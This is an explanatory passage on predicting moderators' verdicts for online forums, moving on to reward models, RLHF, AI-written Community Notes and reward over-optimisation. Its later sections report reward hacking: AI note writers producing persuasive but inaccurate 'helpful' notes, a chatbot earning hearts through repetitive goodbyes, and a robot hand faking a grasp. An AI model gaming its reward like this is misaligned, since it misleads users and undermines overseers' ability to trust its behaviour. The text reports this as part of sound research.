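A moderator who sees the prediction before deciding may go along with it. Suppose a model is right about 80% of comments, and the moderator accepts a third of the predictions they would otherwise have rejected. Its measured accuracy will rise to about 87% even though the model hasn't improved. If the forum then trains the model on those decisions, the model will become more confident in its mistakes.

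Predictions can strongly influence experienced judges. In a 1981 experiment in Philadelphia, which Kleinberg and colleagues describe, researchers gave a random half of 16 judges bail guidelines based on statistical predictions. Across 1,920 cases, those judges' decisions matched the guidelines much more often than the other judges' decisions did. This influence may have helped in a courtroom, where the aim was better decisions, but it would defeat the purpose of a spot check, which is to show the forum what the moderator would have decided alone.

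The simplest protection is for the moderator to record a verdict before seeing the prediction, the votes or the market price. The forum can then show them the prediction and let them change their mind, but it should keep both answers and use the first to measure accuracy. Knowing why a comment is up for review can also influence a moderator. If the queue contains only comments that the model and forecasters disagree about, the moderator may start to see problems where there are none, so the queue should include ordinary comments without labelling them. Second looks should likewise include comments on which the moderator and the model agreed, or the moderator will soon realise that a second request means the model disagreed with them.

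### When the standards change

A forum might decide to allow political jokes after banning them for years. A model trained on old verdicts will keep hiding the jokes, while a forecaster who reads the announcement can adjust the same day. A language model that works from a written policy can also adjust quickly if someone updates the policy.

Unannounced changes in the moderator's standard are harder to notice. If a forum checks 100 comments a month and its agreement with the moderator falls from 92% to 85%, a single month's result has a margin of error of about seven points, so the forum would need around three months to be reasonably sure something had changed. If the new standard affects only 2% of comments, the forum will see about two relevant verdicts a month and may not notice for a year.

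Asking the moderator to judge some old comments again helps identify the cause. If they reach different verdicts on the same comments, their standards have probably changed. If they reach the same verdicts, users are probably posting something new. Valve found a similar change when cheats adapted to its detector.

Giving recent verdicts more weight keeps a model up to date but limits how much it can learn. If a verdict loses half its weight every three months, and the moderator gives 100 verdicts a month, the model will never have the equivalent of more than about 870 equally weighted verdicts. Yeung and colleagues chose repeated rounds for Deep Funding's market partly because each new round brings fresh valuations. Random checks must also include comments the forum has already hidden. Otherwise the moderator will never see the kinds of comment they would now allow.

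### Choosing whose judgment counts

Much of the disagreement about a comment comes from people wanting different things, rather than from error. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) cites a test of a toxicity classifier that scored 0.95 against the majority's labels, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When researchers also counted the labels of people outside the majority, the score fell to 0.73. A better model couldn't fully close that gap, because no single answer will satisfy everyone.

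Jury learning makes the operator choose whose answers to follow. It works like this:

1. A model learns to predict how each person who labelled the training data would rate a new comment.
2. The operator describes a jury of 12, for example six women and six men, with a certain mix of races or political views.
3. The program draws a jury that fits the description, predicts each member's rating and averages them.
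4. It repeats the third step 100 times with different people and uses the median result.

The program models individuals because people in the same group often disagree. It can also find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse a decision, so the operator can see how much the decision depends on who is on the jury.

Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators from Discord, Reddit and other sites to design juries for an imaginary platform, and could analyse 16 of the designs. The share of non-white members on these juries was 2.9 times that among the standard classifier's labellers, who were 74% white. Replacing the standard classifier with the juries changed 13.6% of decisions, mostly on comments that people already disagreed about. The program that predicted the chosen jurors' ratings was off by 0.62 on average, compared with 1.05 for the standard classifier, on a scale where 1 means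 "slightly toxic".

These results show that the choice of jury has practical consequences, but not that the new decisions were better. No real jury met, and an operator could just as easily choose 12 people who share a prejudice. Gordon and colleagues recommend that operators publish their jury's composition and let outsiders try alternatives. That seems necessary, though it helps users only if they have some way to get the composition changed. Stanford HAI's *Who Decides?* (2022) points out that most sites already rely on an implicit jury, made up of the people who labelled the data behind their filters, and that operators rarely know who those people are.

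### Are panels more consistent?

A panel of real people could settle disputed cases, as in *Venire*. It is hard to test whether the same panel would decide the same way twice, because its members would remember each other. *Can Online Juries Make Consistent, Repeatable Decisions?* (Hu, Whiting and Bernstein, 2021) solved this by changing the names participants saw, so that a group could meet again without realising it and judge a similar case.

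The juries were only as consistent as individuals. Part of their consistency came from discussion, which strengthened the majority's initial view. Combining members' opinions without discussion made decisions less consistent.

That last result seems to conflict with the noise calculation, in which a majority of three is more reliable than one juror. A likely explanation is that people's opinions differ in lasting ways. Suppose three people each give the same answer 90% of the time when asked again. If they all agreed the first time, their majority will stay the same 97% of the time. If they split two to one, it will stay the same only 83% of the time, less often than one person's answer would. Disputed comments are the ones that split a panel, so a forum that wants consistent rulings on them should let panel members discuss them and publish the panel's reasons for later panels to follow.

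Perfect consistency may not be the right aim, however. *Second-Order Diversity Revisited* (2014) discusses the legal scholar Heather Gerken's defence of a system in which different juries reach different verdicts in similar cases. When juries vary, people who are always outvoted in the wider population sometimes get to decide. A model of the average juror would remove that possibility.

### Several moderators, or none

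With Christiano's idea of personalised moderators, a forum wouldn't have to choose one moderator for everyone, because different readers could see the same discussion moderated according to different people's judgment. One reader's version could hide jokes while another's promotes them. The forum would need enough verdicts from each moderator to predict their decisions and check those predictions. With ten moderators and 100 checks a month for each, that would mean 1,000 checks a month. A shared model that learns what the moderators have in common would reduce the number of verdicts needed for training, but the predictions for each moderator would still need to be checked separately.

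Personalisation suits matters of taste but works badly for harassment or publishing somebody's address, because the victim is still harmed if other readers can see the comment. A forum would need someone to set one common standard for those cases.

Ordinary community voting is usually underrated in schemes of this kind. With many voters, random errors largely cancel out. If 101 people vote independently and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98% of the time, which few moderators could match. Votes also follow changes in the community's standards without retraining, and there is no single moderator to bribe. Members may accept a decision more readily when they had a part in it.

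But the calculation depends on votes being independent, and real voters copy each other, share biases and sometimes run sockpuppets. Voting is also a poor way to protect an unpopular minority from the majority. It is most useful for judging what members want to read, and least useful for judging whether a comment breaks a rule.

Members can also vote on the moderator instead of on every comment. Once or twice a year, a forum could publish a random sample of the moderator's verdicts, with reasons, and ask members whether the moderator should continue. Reading fifty verdicts would take each member less than two hours. Members could use the vote to remove a moderator for biases that predictors would not correct.

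## How is the same method used to train AI systems?

AI companies train chatbots partly by predicting human verdicts. People can't judge every answer a chatbot writes during training, so the developer asks them to compare a limited number and trains a reward model to predict which answers they would prefer. The reward model then scores the other answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Researchers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback.

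The reward model learns in much the same way as a logistic regression that predicts a moderator from votes. Let $r(x,y)$ be its score for answer $y$ to question $x$. If a person prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$, the usual training error for that pair, as Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, set it out, is

$$-\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))}}.$$

The fraction is the predicted chance that a person would prefer $y_w$. If the model scores two answers 2 and 0.5, it predicts an 82% chance that a person will prefer the first. Its error is 0.20 if they do and 1.70 if they don't.

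| | Forum | AI training |
|---|---|---|
| Items | Comments | Answers from the AI system |
| Signals | Votes, bets or the comment's text | The text of the question and answer |
| Predictor | A model, market or group of forecasters | A reward model |
| Real verdicts | The moderator's decisions on a sample | People's choices between pairs of answers |
| Use of the prediction | Hide, show or promote a comment | Make high-scoring answers more likely |

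The trusted moderator is usually a group of paid annotators who follow the developer's guidelines.

Gooen included AI actions when he described prediction-augmented evaluation in 2018. An AI system would recommend actions by predicting what a human judge would decide, and the judge would check a random sample of the recommendations or the most doubtful ones.

Iterated amplification, Christiano's proposal for extending a human overseer's judgment to harder tasks, inspired the Van Nostrand experiment. In iterated amplification, a person first answers difficult questions with the help of several copies of an AI assistant. Developers then train a new assistant to give the same answers directly, and the person uses copies of it to answer even harder questions. Van Nostrand similarly used evidence her predictors had gathered. But the experiment had only one round, so it is weak evidence about whether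 mistakes would build up over many rounds.

### Learning from votes and citations

Votes on public forums supply millions of comparisons at little cost. Wang and colleagues used about 15 million pairs of answers from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and treated the answer with more net votes as preferred.

The choice of forum made a large difference. Among models trained on 800,000 pairs from a single site, the StackExchange model scored 84% on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model picks the better of two answers. The Reddit model scored 77% and the Quora model 69%. A model trained only on StackExchange's mathematics section still scored 83%, so the votes evidently reflect more than one community's tastes.

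More votes made the models better at spotting answers with deliberate mistakes, but didn't consistently improve their predictions of subjective preferences. Wang and colleagues think this is partly because some human and AI judges favour a particular style, such as longer answers, while the models became more neutral about style as they grew.

They also trained the vote-trained model further on 7,000, 100,000 or 800,000 comparisons from smaller preference datasets. This improved results by more than 5% on many tests, and the gains were largest where there were fewest comparisons. A forum could try the same combination by first training a model on votes to learn what a good comment generally looks like, then correcting it with the moderator's verdicts.

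Citations are another signal that is easy to collect. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on 720,341 pairs of papers to predict which paper in each pair had more citations. An answer counted as correct only if the model chose the right paper with the pair shown in both orders, so random guessing would score about 25%. The model scored 82.7% on test pairs, and 88.5% when predicting which of two conference submissions had the higher review scores.

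They then used a smaller version as the reward model for an AI system that proposes research ideas. Three other AI models rated the trained system's ideas above the original system's 81.5% of the time. With a reward model that had never been trained on citations, the figure was 73%, so much of the improvement probably didn't depend on the citation data. Nobody carried out the ideas, so it is unknown whether they would lead to better research.

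### Training AI to write Community Notes

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) proposes using contributors' ratings to train AI systems that write Community Notes. A reward model would predict how different types of user would rate a draft. It would combine these predictions into an estimate of the score X uses to find notes with support across viewpoints, and training would favour drafts with high estimates. Human contributors would still rate the finished notes and decide which ones X shows.

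Li and colleagues warned that this could produce persuasive but inaccurate notes that people rate as helpful, which they called "helpfulness hacking". It could also push every note towards the same bland style, or produce more notes than people have time to rate. To counter the blandness, they suggested rewarding notes for novelty as well as for a high predicted score.

In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) tested an AI note writer on X for three months. It published 1,614 notes, which they compared with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings. Politically central raters scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. The advantage was smaller among raters nearer either political extreme, particularly on the right.

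But X showed only 13% of the AI notes, compared with 18% of the human ones. AI writers had to wait until enough users had flagged a post, so their notes often came later and received fewer ratings, with a median of 22 compared with 51 for human notes. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes averaged 0.21 and the human notes 0.18. This is good evidence that AI can write notes people find helpful, but the AI writer relied on prompts and web searches, so the study didn't test the proposed training method.

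X's Community Notes team has since put a version of that method into use. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI note writer that includes a version of the chatbot Grok trained on what people had found helpful. A second customised Grok predicts whether people will find a draft helpful, and the system discards weak drafts. Another model uses incoming ratings to identify failing notes and can delete one after only three ratings.

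In June 2026 this system wrote 41% of proposed notes and 52% of those X showed, while using 22% of contributors' ratings. This is strong evidence against the worry about overloading raters. But Miller and colleagues evaluated the system as a whole, so we can't tell from these figures how much the training contributed. They also measured helpfulness rather than accuracy. Fact-checkers could test for helpfulness hacking by checking random samples of notes from the trained and untrained versions of Grok.

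### When training searches for high scores

A forum mostly uses its predictor to sort comments that people have already written. Training searches for answers that the predictor will score highly, so the predictor's mistakes matter far more.

Suppose a reward model greatly overrates one answer in 1,000. A forum that used it to score 10,000 comments a month would misjudge about ten of them. If an AI system wrote 10,000 answers to one question and kept the one with the highest score, it would almost certainly keep an overrated one. Training gradually has a similar effect.

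A high score can also be the wrong goal even when the prediction is accurate. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model at Meta to predict whether users would react to a chatbot's message with a heart, which they do for about one message in 1,000. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the model's average prediction had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users. Even with only ten versions, the 95% interval is about 0.80 to 0.99.

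Meta hadn't trained any of those ten directly to earn hearts. When it trained two new versions to do so, users gave 9.7% more hearts to one and 28% more to the other, whose training put three times as much weight on hearts. Both versions scored lower on helpfulness and safety, however, and pushing too hard for hearts led to repetitive endings such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Users often leave a heart as they end a conversation, so saying goodbye was an easy way to earn one. The reward model correctly predicted that hearts would increase, but a heart is a user's opinion and not a considered verdict on the answer.

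Training can also raise the predicted verdict while the real one gets worse, which researchers call reward over-optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human verdicts would have cost too much, they used a large reward model instead and treated its scores as the real verdicts. They trained smaller reward models on its choices between pairs of answers, then used those to improve a language model. The large model's scores first rose and then fell, while the smaller models' scores kept rising.

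In the simplest version, the language model writes $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest predicted score. The true improvement closely followed

$$R(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}},$$

where $d$ measures how far the selected answers have moved from what the language model normally writes. The constant $\alpha$ reflects how useful the reward model is at first, and $\beta$ how quickly it becomes misleading. If $\alpha$ were 1 and $\beta$ were 0.3, the best choice would be to pick from about 43 answers. Picking from about 180,000 would give no improvement over taking the first answer.

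Larger reward models and more comparisons delayed the decline, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Some newer methods train directly on people's preferences without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that these methods also over-optimise.

More data brings surprisingly small gains. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved that in a simplified model the largest possible improvement grows roughly as

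$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\,K)},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$, which equals $d^2$ in the earlier formula, limits how far training can move the AI system from its starting point. A developer with few comparisons should therefore stop training early, because going further mostly exploits the reward model's errors.

They tested the formula with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, again using a large AI model as the judge. For their smallest reward model, the square root of $\log M$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the best improvement. $\log M$ itself explained 99.0%, so the exact form is less certain than the general pattern of rapidly diminishing returns. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the square root of $\log M$ by only about 40%.

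### Fresh verdicts during training

The limit that Aouad and colleagues proved applies to comparisons chosen without knowing which answers training will favour. A developer can instead pause training partway through, ask people to judge the system's current answers, and update the reward model. Like a forum's continuing spot checks, this finds errors in the reward model that didn't matter until the system began to exploit them.

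Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit of retraining the reward model during reinforcement learning, where the true improvement followed $d(\alpha-\beta\ln d)$. If the developer splits training into $k$ equal rounds and trains a new reward model for each, the formula predicts an extra improvement of $\beta d\ln k$. Four rounds add $1.39\,\beta d$, and 16 rounds add twice as much. The calculation assumes $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round, which Gao and colleagues didn't test.

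Collecting new verdicts doesn't help when the judges are wrong. Gao and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which a robot hand trained on human feedback learned to look as if it was grasping a ball when it wasn't. More verdicts from people watching the same misleading view would have rewarded the same behavior.

Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tested how few expert verdicts this approach needs. They trained one small model to write short stories and another, Claude Haiku 4.5, to plan AI safety experiments. A stronger AI model acted as the expert, giving each piece it reviewed a written assessment and a score. A copy of the model in training served as the cheap judge. Every few hundred steps, the expert assessed new work and the judge learned from those assessments.

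They compared the results with training on the expert's scores alone, which took roughly 100,000 of them:

| Method | Share of the full improvement: stories | Share of the full improvement: experiment plans |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap judge, never updated | 8% | 39% |
| Cheap judge with updated grading instructions | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert assessments | Up to 35%, with 30 times fewer |
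| Cheap judge retrained on expert assessments | About 80% with up to 20 times fewer, or 100% with 3 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

Retraining the judge model clearly worked best. For the experiment plans, giving it new grading instructions did no better than leaving it unchanged. In the story task, a judge trained only on the expert's scores became misleading within 200 steps of every update, while one trained on the expert's full written assessments took much longer to become misleading. A moderator who explains each verdict may therefore give a model far more to learn from than one who only clicks "hide" or "keep".

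When Ye and Benton used the expert's assessments to write grading instructions, having the expert assess the pieces on which the cheap judge was most inconsistent, or disagreed most with the expert, worked no better than picking pieces at random. They ran each method only once or twice, so small differences between methods could be due to chance.

The largest uncertainty is whether human experts would give the same results, since they may be less consistent than an AI model and can't assess thousands of stories in a few hours. *Density-Guided Response Optimization* (2026) describes a small comparison of AI judges with human experts, using 200 examples and three experts for each community. In one Reddit community, the AI judges matched the experts' majority view 78% of the time, although the experts' agreement with each other was only 0.46 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

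A developer could use AI judges for most assessments, have people judge a random sample of the newest answers in each round, and keep some of those human verdicts for testing. If the reward model's scores keep rising while the human verdicts on those answers become less favourable, the developer should stop and return to an earlier version, because Ye and Benton found over-optimisation difficult to reverse.
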